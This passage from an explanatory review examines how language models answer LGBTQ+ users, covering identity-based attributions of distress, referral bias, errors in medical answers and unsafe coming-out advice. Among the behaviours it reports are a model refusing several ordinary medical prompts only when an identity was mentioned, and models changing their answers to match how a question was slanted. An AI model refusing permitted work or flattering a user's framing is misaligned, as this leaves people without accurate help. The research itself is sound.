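| No sentence | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Trans writers got such explanations about twice as often as gay writers, and immigrants got them most often. The rates were highest for posts that didn't mention suicide. A likely reason is that replies to suicidal people focus on keeping them safe, which leaves less space for theories about the cause. If so, the lower rates in the first column understate how often such explanations appear in ordinary conversations about loneliness or work.

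The judge flagged 0.6% of replies to suicidal posts that stated no identity (bottom row), so the 0.9% for bisexual writers is barely above the baseline.

The rates behind these averages also varied widely between models. When trans writers posted about suicide, Qwen3.5-9B attributed their distress to being trans in 9.9% of replies and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 6.9%, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.6% and Phi-4-mini never did. Across all nine marginalised identities, Gemini attributed distress to the writer's identity in 4.6% of replies to suicidal posts and 8.7% of replies to self-harm posts, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. Qwen's figures were almost the same.

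Goel and colleagues chose Cohen's h as their effect size. It measures the difference between two proportions, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. They didn't report the values, but the rates for Gemini and Qwen give about 0.3 on the suicidal posts and 0.5 on the self-harm posts.

When a writer's stated identity changed, a model sometimes kept nearly the whole sentence in its reply and changed only the cause of the distress. It told a suicidal woman worried about her husband's reaction that she seemed to carry shame about her emotions when she was straight, and about her bisexuality when she was bisexual. Another writer's feelings were linked to "deep distress" when the writer was cisgender and to "severe depression and gender dysphoria" when the writer was trans. Neither writer had mentioned shame about sexuality or distress about gender.

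Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering. They took the term from a study in which medical students wrote sympathetically about refugee patients but saw them mainly through the hardship they assumed refugees had suffered.

### What the larger test leaves open

Like Callihoo and colleagues' study, this one uses an abrupt opening statement. The added sentence can also change what the rest of a post means. A bisexual woman who fears her husband's reaction might well have something to tell him about her sexuality, so the model's guess is less far-fetched than it would be in a post about rent. The student and teacher versions show that not every personal detail produces the effect, but being a student is also less likely to be a source of shame.

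One of the researchers checked the judge on 50 replies, confirming 24 of the 25 it had flagged and finding no attributions in the 25 it hadn't. The flagged cases are therefore mostly real. But with only 25 unflagged replies checked, the judge could have missed attributions in up to about 11% of unflagged replies. That is more than most of the rates in the table, so the true rates could be a good deal higher.

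Under the clinician's instructions, attributions to marginalised identities fell to 0.3% on the suicidal posts and 0.8% on the self-harm posts. But the instructions also limited replies to people in crisis to under about 150 words and excluded general advice, which mostly removed the part of the reply where such explanations occur. The models also mentioned identity less overall, including for useful purposes.

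The models sometimes made good use of a writer's identity by suggesting suitable help. Under the simple prompt, 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers in the suicidal and self-harm sets offered a specialised resource, most often the Trevor Project or Trans Lifeline. Telling a suicidal gay teenager about a helpline for LGBTQ+ young people uses his identity without claiming to know why he wants to die. The models attributed distress to identity most often when the writer was an immigrant, but fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants offered specialised resources.

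Most of the six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a current flagship. ChatGPT 5.3 mentioned LGBTQIA+ identities more often than these models did, so we can't assume newer models mention them less.

### Narrower stories about queer characters

Some of the habit may come from how models represent queer people in general. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar studied this through role-play in *Unequal Voices* (2025, since updated with newer models). They asked four open-weight models, which anyone can download, to act out everyday scenes with a landlord, a doctor, a friend or an employer, and to write letters of recommendation. In each prompt they varied only the description of one character, using a queer identity such as "trans woman" or "gay man", an explicitly non-queer identity such as "straight man", or just "man", "woman" or "person".

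The prompts deliberately left the subject open. When a friend asked about holiday plans, Google's Gemma 3, answering as a cisgender man, described a small gathering with his ageing parents. Answering as a gay man, it described a family that didn't understand him and an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Both answers are plausible, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model kept choosing conflict for queer characters across hundreds of answers.

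To find out, they sorted the replies into topics with software and compared how often each topic came up for each group. Their measure, topic divergence, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two lists of topic frequencies P and Q:

divergence = ½ × Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ × Σ Q(t) log₂[Q(t)/M(t)]

Here t runs over the topics and M is the average of P and Q. The result is 0 if both groups discuss the same topics equally often and 1 if they have no topics in common. For example, the divergence is about 0.09 if 40% of a model's workplace conversations with queer employees are about discrimination and 60% about deadlines, while the figures for other employees are 10% and 90%.

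Ghosal and colleagues found that queer characters talked about significantly different topics than both other groups, in every setting and with every model. Their conversations more often turned to pronouns, discrimination and conflict. In the medical scenes, queer patients talked disproportionately about sexual health or transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. The researchers compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a trans patient comes in with an ordinary injury and the doctor asks about their gender. The groups shared many themes in recommendation letters, so models don't bring up identity everywhere.

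LGBTQ+ annotators could also often tell which texts were about queer characters after the researchers removed the identity words. From the annotators' guesses, the researchers estimated that 38% of Gemma's texts for queer characters and 74% of Llama 3.3's revealed the character's identity. This is weaker evidence of narrowness than the texts' topics are, because a text can reveal that someone is gay by mentioning his partner.

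Role-play also exaggerates the problem. A writer who knows only that a character is a "gay man" will probably use that detail, whereas a real user supplies others. But one scene was close to emotional support, because the model had to play someone whose friend, with a stated identity, was having a bad week and needed reassurance.

### Mental health assessments in emergency cases

Treating identity as the problem would matter more if it affected which patients models judged to need psychiatric attention. Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and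 mental health evaluation.

The best-known result is that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, but accounts of the study differ on the baseline. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* compares the rate with what was "clinically indicated", while the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares it with the rate for "other groups". The first comparison alone wouldn't show unequal treatment, because a model that sent nearly everybody for an assessment would also exceed what was clinically indicated. Still, the recommendations did change when only the patient's background changed, so over-referral of everybody can't be the whole explanation.

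LGBTQ+ people have higher rates of depression, so some extra screening might be defensible. But Hopelab found that the gap in depressive symptoms among young Americans was about twofold, which gives little support for a sixfold increase, though the comparison is rough because the patients and outcomes differ.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases, regardless of the clinical details. The older GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

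These models were answering a clinician's question about a patient, so the figures don't measure how often a chatbot would send a gay user with a work problem to a therapist. They suggest that the tendency won't automatically disappear in newer models, though GPT-5 is no longer current.

### When it helps to mention minority stress

Human therapists have a similar habit. Anzani, Sacchi and Prunas (2021), in *Microaggressions towards lesbian and transgender women*, had 135 Italian psychotherapists listen to a recording of a new client describing her panic attacks. The same actress played a straight, a lesbian and a transgender woman, and only the first phrase differed. The therapists then rated the relevance of ten possible questions from 1 to 7. Five were about the client's symptoms and history, and five were about her sexual identity, such as how she had experienced discovering it.

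The therapists rated the relevance of the identity questions at an average of 3.34 for the straight client, 4.11 for the lesbian and 4.64 for the transgender woman. Even for the transgender woman, they rated the ordinary clinical questions as more relevant, at 5.25. So they were still paying attention to the panic attacks, but one phrase had made her identity seem like part of the problem.

Anzani and colleagues count this as a bias, but the opposite is also a mistake. Mizock and Lundquist (2016), in *Missteps in Psychotherapy With Transgender Clients*, interviewed 45 transgender and gender nonconforming people about their therapists' mistakes. These included both "gender inflation", making too much of gender, and "gender avoidance", not discussing it. A chatbot that avoided overemphasizing identity by never mentioning it would be making the second mistake.

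The case for bringing up minority stress is strongest when the user has already linked their distress to their identity. If a man writes that his colleagues stopped inviting him to lunch after learning he was gay, a reply that treats this as an ordinary personality clash ignores the link he has drawn. Naming the strain of being excluded for being gay could help him see that he isn't at fault. Other users may not have made the link. Someone who has spent years hiding a relationship from everyone at work may not realise how tiring it is until somebody suggests it. Goel and colleagues accept that an identity-linked explanation can be right and may make the user feel understood.

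When a user hasn't connected their distress to being LGBTQ+, the main argument for caution is that a group average can't explain why one person is unhappy. A model that always named identity as the cause would often be wrong about something personal, and the user may have heard the same theory from relatives who think being gay makes people miserable.

The disagreement gets smaller once we separate the things a reply can do. The student who couldn't sleep before her exams might get any of these:

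| Reply to the student | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Suggests a revision plan and a regular bedtime | That her sleep has nothing to do with being a lesbian |
| Asks what goes through her mind at night | Very little |
| Asks whether being a lesbian has been hard lately | That her identity is worth singling out |
| Says that hiding who you are is exhausting and ruins sleep | That she hides it, and that this is the cause |

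Goel and colleagues suggest that models should express uncertainty and invite clarification before connecting identity with distress. That is better than asserting a cause, but asking about identity isn't neutral either, since Anzani and colleagues counted such questions as microaggressions. The open question in the second row is usually a safer start. If her parents have just found out about her girlfriend, she can say so, which gives the model a reason to discuss it, and if she is worried about organic chemistry, the conversation can stay on that.

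An open question does have a drawback, because some users mention their identity so that the chatbot will take it into account. If the reply ignores it, they may feel that the chatbot, like other people they have told, is avoiding the subject. A brief acknowledgement may be enough for them. None of these experiments asked LGBTQ+ users which replies they would have preferred, so we don't know how often they would have welcomed a mention of their identity that coders called unnecessary.

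### Generic and over-focused at the same time

A reply can be both too general and too focused on the user's identity, because other people share that identity and a model can write at length about them as a group without using anything else the user said.

In an example from Callihoo and colleagues, a gay man asked ChatGPT why he could no longer laugh. It told him that being gay can add an extra layer, and that many gay men carry social pressure, memories of rejection and a habit of using humour as a shield. This part of the reply looks personal because it refers to something he disclosed. Yet apart from the remark about humour, it would fit almost any gay man with almost any problem. It would also give him little idea of what to do, because it was about experiences he hadn't mentioned.

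The paired replies in Goel and colleagues' study show this replacement. When a writer worried about rent was presented as White, the reply mentioned their "financial worries". When the same writer was presented as an immigrant, the corresponding sentence mentioned "your immigration status" instead. The model had replaced a fact about the writer's life with an assumption about immigrants, which made the reply more focused on identity and less specific to the writer.

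To detect unnecessary focus on identity, both teams kept the problem the same and changed the user's identity. Detecting generic replies requires keeping the identity the same and changing the problem, which none of the studies in this section did. If the gay man who can't laugh, the one in pain and the one whose colleagues avoid him all get the same paragraph about rejection, the reply is generic, however often it mentions that they are gay.

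Scales that reward attention to identity could miss this combination, or even encourage it. One trait on the 2024 scale that Lissak and colleagues used was whether a reply fitted states such as depression or minority stress. An evaluator could credit a reply for mentioning minority stress even if the teenager had only asked about exams. Developers who trained a model to score well on such a trait might stop it from ignoring LGBTQ+ users' identities but teach it to attribute all their problems to those identities.

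## How models answer direct questions about sexuality and gender

When a student who can't sleep before her exams mentions that she is a lesbian, a chatbot can easily say too much about her sexuality. This problem, called unnecessary identity focus, rarely arises when someone asks whether it is normal to be gay, because the question is about identity. The harder problem is deciding how definite the answer should be, which depends on what the user is asking for.

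| Kind of question | Example | What a useful answer needs | How models tend to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Is it normal to be gay? | A plain yes, and some interest in why the user asks | Kindly and correctly, but in general terms |
| Self-understanding | Am I trans? | Clear terms and good questions, without a verdict | Almost no research |
| Fact | Will testosterone make me infertile? | Correct information for the user's body, age and country | Fluently, with many errors in 2024 models |
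| Contested policy or ethics | Should minors get puberty blockers? | The evidence, how certain it is, and the main positions | Often in line with how the user worded the question |

The same question can fit more than one row. A woman who asks whether it is wrong to be bisexual may want comfort or may want to know what her church teaches.

### Is it normal to be gay?

The World Health Organization (WHO) removed homosexuality from its classification of diseases in 1990, and the current edition no longer lists being transgender as a mental disorder. The medical question is settled, so a chatbot can tell anyone that being gay or trans isn't an illness without balancing that against an opposing medical view. The chatbots that Ma and colleagues' interviewees used in 2023 already gave this answer.

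*Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the US LGBTQ+ advocacy organisation GLAAD, describes a much worse answer from Meta's Llama 4. When GLAAD asked about "unwanted same-sex attraction" in April 2025, the model listed conversion therapy among the approaches that "some individuals explore". Meta had just announced that its models would "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". The timing suggests a connection, but GLAAD published only one reply and didn't report how often Llama 4 mentioned conversion therapy or whether earlier versions had also done so.

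GLAAD points out that promoters of conversion therapy use the phrase "unwanted same-sex attraction" to make the practice sound respectable, and that people struggling with their sexuality often search for the phrase. A frightened teenager who uses it in a question may have picked it up from a website or a pastor. The model should tell them that attempts to change sexual orientation don't work and do harm, and then find out what they are afraid of.

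### Supportive replies with subtler faults

Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025), in *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, tested how models answer the public's questions about trans people. In late 2023, they put 825 questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, to ChatGPT and Llama. Most of the questions were hostile to trans people, but most of the replies were supportive. About 12% of the replies were openly transphobic, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026).

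The researchers were more interested in the faults of the supportive replies. Michael Ann DeVito, a team member, told the university that the models handled simple questions well, such as how to use they/them pronouns, but struggled with complicated ones, especially about medicine. DeVito compared them to allies who want to help "but haven't done the reading". Much of the models' information was out of date. A reply might describe the evidence for gender-affirming care accurately, then add that the user had a right to disagree.

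Cisgender members of the team often missed hints of prejudice that trans members noticed, and the trans members sometimes disagreed with one another. The team used its own knowledge of trans communities to interpret the replies. This is a good way to find subtle faults, but it makes the 12% figure hard to reproduce because another team might judge the same replies differently. Both models are also long out of date, and nobody seems to have asked newer ones the same questions.

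Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, found a similar difference between readers. In 2024 they interviewed 25 people, nine of them non-binary or transgender, and showed them stories that ChatGPT 3.5 had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or a person of unspecified gender. The characters did ordinary things such as buying a car or applying for jobs, but the non-binary ones often spent the story promoting inclusion or coping with misgendering. One chose a car whose ability to "accommodate diverse needs" supposedly reflected their fluid identity.

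One non-binary participant was offended that the model had turned a person into "an object of struggle". Another found a story inauthentic and unintentionally funny. The men and women also noticed the heavy emphasis on identity, but two of the men saw nothing wrong with it. Not every cliché was specific to stories about non-binary characters. The researchers counted "resilience" 21 times in those 40 stories and 27 times in the 40 about women.

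ChatGPT wrote these stories from prompts that gave no details about the character except gender, so the study doesn't measure how it answers people's questions about themselves. The participants' suggestions are still relevant to such questions. Several wanted the model to ask for more context before answering, and some wanted it to stop giving everything a positive ending.

### Am I trans?

Some questions about one's own identity have fairly direct answers. One of the women interviewed in 2023 had asked whether she was still bisexual while in a relationship with a man. She was, in the ordinary sense of the word, because "bisexual" describes attraction, not the sex of a current partner. A model can tell her this and let her decide whether the label suits her.

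The answer to "Am I trans?" depends on feelings that only the user can report and may not yet understand. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that they hate how their body is changing and asks whether this means they are trans. Calling this a clear sign of gender dysphoria would be jumping to a conclusion, since many teenagers dislike puberty and most of them aren't trans. So would blaming social media or low self-esteem. A better reply would explain that some people who feel this way are trans and others aren't, and ask what bothers the teenager about the changes and how long they have felt this way. It could also mention that they don't have to choose a label right away.

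Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of how models answer this question. In the experiments on mentioned identities, the writer had already stated one. We therefore don't know whether current chatbots tend to confirm what a questioning user suspects, cast doubt on it, or ask about it.

### Facts about health, law and transition

In a 2025 survey by LGBT Tech, which GLAAD cites, 73% of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about AI spreading misinformation, and the same share hoped AI would help people find accurate and inclusive information.

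Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, measured the accuracy of medical answers. They wrote 38 prompts with clinicians who specialise in LGBTQ+ health. Some were one-line questions, such as whether lesbian women need Pap smears (tests for cervical cancer), and others were invented patient notes ending in a question. Twenty-one prompts mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 17 did not, and most formed pairs. The researchers sent them to the May 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and a Stanford medical assistant built on GPT-4. Two medically trained reviewers rated each reply without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settled disagreements.

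| | Prompts that mention an LGBTQIA+ identity | Prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate replies, range over the four models | 43% to 62% | 47% to 65% |
| Appropriate replies, worst model | 4 of 21 (Gemini) | 4 of 17 (Gemini) |
| Appropriate replies, best model | 12 of 21 (Stanford) | 9 of 17 (GPT-4o) |

The models were about equally unreliable with and without a stated identity. With so few prompts, a single reply changes a model's rate by 5 or 6 percentage points, so the study could not have detected a modest difference. But the kinds of error differed. Reviewers generally marked more replies as biased when the prompt mentioned an identity, and Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer three of those prompts but none of the others.

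"Inappropriate" covers both trivial and dangerous errors. Claude 3 Haiku correctly told lesbian women that they need screening, but reviewers marked the reply down because it gave the American Cancer Society's recommended starting age as 21 instead of 25. Gemini made a much worse error when a trans man asked whether testosterone would make him infertile. It told him that testosterone suppresses sperm production and that he could freeze his sperm first. Trans men don't produce sperm. He might need to know about freezing eggs, which the reply didn't mention.

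We would expect Gemini's mistake from a model that associates "man" with a particular body. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, tested 16 models for this association, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and compared the probabilities of different endings. Most models strongly linked men and women to particular sex characteristics, and these links were stronger in larger models. Some models gave random nouns a higher probability than words such as "nonbinary". Most also linked trans and non-binary terms with mental illness. The study measured probabilities for sentence fragments, so a chatbot may still answer a full question correctly. But the results give a reason to doubt that larger models will make fewer such mistakes without specific training.

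Chatbots that search the web can also cite an unreliable source. Just Tech's *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* shows a search summary that cited a blog post by the American College of Pediatricians, which the article describes as an anti-LGBTQ+ disinformation group. The group is easy to confuse with the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US paediatricians, because their names are similar.

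A legal answer that is correct for one user can endanger another. GLAAD counts more than 60 countries that criminalise same-sex relationships. In those countries, advice about coming out at work that relies on legal protections could lead to the user's arrest, so the model needs to establish which country the user is in before it answers.

### Bias that models deny when asked

A model can give an impeccable answer about equality and still treat trans people differently in other tasks. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. Asked directly, the models showed no bias. The researchers then gave them ten words at a time, five positive and five negative, and told them to match each word with "transgender" or "cisgender". They calculated a score for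 each topic:

bias = N(trans) / [P(trans) + N(trans)] + P(cis) / [P(cis) + N(cis)] − 1

Here N and P are the numbers of negative and positive words that the model matched with each group. If it matches "transgender" with four negative words and one positive, and "cisgender" with one negative and four positive, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. An even split scores 0. Most scores were above 0 in both languages, and the bias was consistent for appearance, risk and truthfulness.

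This doesn't necessarily mean the models treat trans people as dangerous or dishonest. A lot of writing about trans people describes the risks they face, which could also link "transgender" with words about risk. "Cisgender" is also rare outside discussions of gender, so the two terms being compared aren't equally familiar.

In a second test, the models had to give a medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender, knowing only each patient's name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. The GPT and Gemini models gave the transgender patient significantly more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexual health tests and mental health care. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care. When the models had to explain their choice, the preference in gynaecology often shrank, but the preference in mental health did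 not shrink and sometimes grew.

The models had to pick one patient and had no clinical reason to prefer either, so they may have relied on group averages. When Hirsch and colleagues added symptoms of equal urgency, the bias shrank but didn't disappear. Emotional support is more like the version with symptoms, because users describe their problems. Still, the same link between being trans and needing mental health care also appeared in the emergency department cases and in the replies to distressed writers. Nobody seems to have tested the successors to all seven models this way.

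### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Chang and colleagues also used three prompts about puberty blockers, which are drugs that pause puberty. In one, they asked the model to explain why prescribing these drugs to a trans child is dangerous. In another, they asked why it is not dangerous, and in the third, they asked for the benefits and risks.

The Stanford assistant's answers changed with the wording of the question. When the prompt presupposed danger, it mentioned possible psychological harm but left out possible benefit and the position of the leading medical societies. When the prompt presupposed safety, it cited the Endocrine Society's support and said that bone density usually recovers after treatment, a claim the reviewers considered unproven. It gave a balanced answer only to the neutral question. The assistant was sycophantic in both directions, so a worried father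 and his trans daughter could each get evidence for their own view.

PinkNews' *We asked seven AI tools to list 'pros and cons' of transphobia* (2025) put a similar request to seven chatbots, and ChatGPT listed "cohesion with traditionalist groups" as an advantage of transphobia. This answer is weak evidence of prejudice because the journalists had asked for three advantages, but it does show that a model may supply arguments for whatever a question presupposes.

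Sometimes the model takes a side. EDGE Media Network's *X's AI Chatbot Grok Sparks Outrage* quotes Grok's reply to a user who asked whether gender-affirming care for minors is child abuse. Grok answered yes and claimed that evidence shows high rates of regret. Studies have generally found low rates, although few have tracked long-term outcomes for people treated as minors. This single reply on a public platform doesn't show how Grok usually answers.

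### What professional bodies agree on and dispute

DeVito objects to models presenting trans healthcare as a question with several sides because, she says, "the science is actually really settled". She cites very high satisfaction with gender-affirming procedures. I think the science is settled on some questions but less settled on others than she suggests.

The major medical and psychological associations condemn conversion therapy and agree that being gay, bisexual or trans is not a mental illness. They disagree much more about medical treatment for minors. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the Endocrine Society have supported access to puberty blockers and hormones for some adolescents after careful assessment. The Cass Review, commissioned by England's health service, concluded in 2024 that the evidence for these treatments was weak, and the service stopped prescribing puberty blockers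 routinely. Sweden and Finland had already become more restrictive. The review also urged caution about social transition in children, which means living under a new name and pronouns without medical treatment.

Whether conversion therapy is acceptable and how well medical treatments for trans minors work are separate questions, though people on both sides sometimes treat them as one. Doubts about puberty blockers for 13-year-olds are no reason to doubt that trans people exist or to suggest therapy to change them, and the consensus against conversion therapy isn't evidence of how well a particular drug works. A chatbot misleads users if it presents "both sides" of conversion therapy or describes medical treatment for minors as settled.

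### Different languages, countries and religions

Models sometimes answer the same question differently in different languages, though facts about health shouldn't depend on the language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on policy questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8% and Mistral on 50.0%. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that what models treat as neutral on political topics also shifts with the language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models gave culturally different answers to the same everyday requests for advice when the language changed.

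*Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (2024) tested how ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard responded to homophobic statements accompanied by details of the speaker's country or religion. Both changed their replies according to those details. ChatGPT tended to treat disapproval of homosexuality as a cultural difference, while Bard put more emphasis on human rights.

Some of this variation is useful. A gay man in a country that criminalises gay sex needs different advice about coming out from a gay man in Spain, but both should get the same answer about whether being gay is an illness. Models may also assume too much tolerance. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with international surveys on topics including homosexuality. The models, some as old as GPT-2, rated most topics as more acceptable across cultures than the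 surveys had found. A current model with the same tendency might underestimate how badly a user's neighbours would react to them coming out.

### What developers tell their models to do

Under the late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, models should take an objective point of view by default. On subjects with several perspectives, they should describe the significant ones fairly and give more attention to those with better evidence and wider support. On moral questions, they should usually give context without taking a side, but should plainly condemn violations of fundamental human rights. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, under which models should put these users' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support offline.

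Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is similar on contested subjects. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but it should also avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It should care about users' long-term wellbeing and avoid flattering them or encouraging unhealthy dependence. Anthropic's own app is for adults, but Claude should take account of signs that a user is a minor without guessing their age from thin evidence.

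Under either set of rules, a model should not recommend conversion therapy, and should explain the disagreement over puberty blockers. "Is it wrong to be gay?" is harder to answer. Cultures and religions disagree about the morality of gay relationships, so a model that took the rule on moral questions literally could reply with a survey of world opinion, which would be a terrible answer to give a frightened 15-year-old. Under these documents, a model should also work out what the user needs. That should prevent such a reply, but only if the model recognises that the user is asking for reassurance.

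### The executive order and GLAAD's report

The US government and GLAAD have pushed developers in opposite directions. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order names "transgenderism" among the concepts it objects to. It applies only to government purchases, but it could affect other users too if developers prefer to train one model for everyone.

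GLAAD's June 2026 report states that "neutrality is no longer an option". It asks companies to consult LGBTQ+ experts, train on more representative data and base health answers on medical consensus. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI* objects that GLAAD wants companies to censor speech and information the group considers homophobic.

The two documents disagree less about facts than their language suggests. Conversion therapy is harmful and ineffective, so a truth-seeking model would have to say so, as GLAAD wants. The documents disagree about values, such as whether a model should use a trans person's pronouns as a matter of course. Scheuerman and colleagues want models to abandon "value-neutral" answers on such questions, while the order treats much of what they recommend as ideology.

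Nobody seems to have published a comparison of answers about sexuality or gender from before and after either document. The Llama 4 reply came three months before the order, so the order can't have caused it. Anyone can check whether a new model has the old problems by sending it the old questions and comparing the replies. Chang and colleagues published their prompts and annotated replies for this purpose. GLAAD goes too far in arguing that outsiders can't determine whether the problems remain without more openness about training, though secrecy does make it hard to find the cause of a bias.

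### Should a chatbot affirm by default?

Those who want affirmation by default point out that many LGBTQ+ people have already heard plenty of doubt. A trans teenager whose parents call their identity a phase doesn't need to hear the same from a chatbot. Affirming someone's identity also doesn't commit anyone to treatment, since a chatbot can use a new name without recommending a drug. Delay matters too, because puberty continues in the meantime and some of its changes are hard to reverse.

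Others fear that a chatbot will confirm a questioning minor's conclusion too quickly. *Helpful or Harmful?*, published by Genspect, an organisation critical of medical transition for young people, argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT lean towards trans-positive replies because their developers think these are safer. People can share the concern without being hostile to trans people, because a chatbot has only the teenager's account, tends to follow the wording of a question, and can agree with an idea the teenager formed a few hours earlier. Genspect presents an alternative called Detrans.ai, which searches accounts from people who stopped or reversed a transition and uses them in its answers. If those accounts come mostly from people for whom transition went badly, the tool would replace one bias with another.

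Neither side has direct evidence about how chatbots answer minors who are questioning their identity. The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because a chatbot can treat a teenager with respect without deciding who they are. It can use the name they ask for and tell them that being trans would be fine, while leaving open whether they are trans. The two sides would still disagree about whether using a new name is harmless, given the Cass Review's caution about social transition.

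Some users instead want an answer consistent with their faith. Suppose a devout Muslim or Catholic man tells a chatbot that he is attracted to men and asks how to live by his religion. A chatbot that only tells him to accept himself and find an affirming community ignores his question about religion. In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association recommended that therapists help such clients explore the conflict without deciding in advance how the clients should identify or live. A chatbot could do the same by explaining what his tradition teaches and where believers disagree, and by helping him think about celibacy if he is considering it. It should still tell him that his attraction isn't an illness and that therapy to remove it is likely to hurt him, because his faith doesn't change the medical evidence.

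## Advice that ignores the user's circumstances, and other harms

Coming out to a brother can bring the user closer to him or get the user hurt, depending largely on the brother. A chatbot that has no information about him can still offer tips for the conversation. Those tips will suit a tolerant family, but they can harm a user whose family isn't tolerant.

There are three kinds of evidence for harms like this. Some researchers have published a chatbot's actual replies, which show what it wrote but not what a user would have done next. Others have asked users to recall replies, which shows how the advice struck them, but we can't check the wording. A few have measured people's feelings or intentions after they used a chatbot or read its replies. This is the closest we have to evidence of harm, but these researchers mostly studied the general public or other minorities.

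### Advice for a tolerant setting

The clearest cases are from 2023. Ma and colleagues collected theirs in interviews. Lissak and colleagues wrote to ChatGPT that July, posing as teenagers they had invented, and published the replies.

| Who asked | What the chatbot advised | What it overlooked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay man whose colleagues excluded him from lunch | Quit the job and try to improve himself | Whether he could afford to | User's recollection |
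| Users with unsupportive parents | Come out to them | How the parents might react | Researchers' summary |
| Boy of 15 in Afghanistan, asking about telling school friends | Perhaps start with a close friend | The death penalty | Published reply |
| Ultra-Orthodox Jewish girl attracted to women | Talk to a trusted rabbi, counsellor or religious leader | That some might suggest conversion therapy | Published reply |
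| Lesbian of 16 who wanted to tell her older brother | Five tips for the conversation | That he wanted to kill gay people | Published reply |

If the man had quit his job because his colleagues ate without him, he would have lost his income. The advice to improve himself also implied that he had caused the problem. But we have only his memory of the reply, so we don't know what else he told the chatbot or what else it suggested.

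The evidence about unsupportive parents is weaker still. Ma and colleagues give this as an example of dangerous advice and say that chatbots assumed a friendly environment when the opposite was true, but they don't quote anyone who received such advice. The danger is real, since some parents throw their children out for being gay, but we can't tell from the paper how often chatbots gave this advice or how they worded it.

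The last two cases in the table involve different mistakes from the one in Afghanistan. The 16-year-old's first message didn't mention that her brother was hostile. When the researchers added that he hated gay people and wanted to kill them, ChatGPT told her that coming out to him might not be safe and suggested finding support elsewhere. It could give safe advice once it had this information, but it hadn't asked. The boy had said that he was from Afghanistan, but ChatGPT still didn't mention the death penalty. It told him to put his wellbeing first and surround himself with supportive people, which is little use to someone who could die if a friend exposes him.

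ChatGPT's reply to the ultra-Orthodox girl was more careful than the paper's main text suggests. Lissak and colleagues warn that a rabbi with experience of the subject would typically be one who recommends conversion therapy. But the full reply specified someone sensitive and understanding, and also mentioned organisations for LGBTQ+ people in religious communities. This is decent advice if she can find such a rabbi, but she would have to work out who was safe before speaking to him, and it would be hard to ask around without people wondering why. ChatGPT didn't warn her about conversion therapy or that the rabbi might tell her parents.

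Lissak and colleagues also had native speakers translate their messages into Hebrew, Russian and Arabic. They expected less accepting replies, but the replies were just as supportive as in English. That is good for a teenager who asks whether being gay is an illness, but it also means ChatGPT wasn't noticeably more cautious with users writing in Arabic. The researchers found a similar problem with Bard, which often recommended LGBTQ+ organisations, but always American ones.

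The researchers picked these conversations as examples, so they don't show how common such advice was, even in 2023. Nobody seems to have published current models' replies to the same messages. A newer model may well warn the boy in Afghanistan, but it can't account for the brother unless the girl mentions him or the model asks.

### Why safety ratings can miss the danger

The human evaluators in the same study nevertheless gave ChatGPT high marks for safety. They had only the teenager's Reddit post to go on, so they could mark a reply down for ignoring something the teenager had written, but they couldn't know what the teenager had left out.

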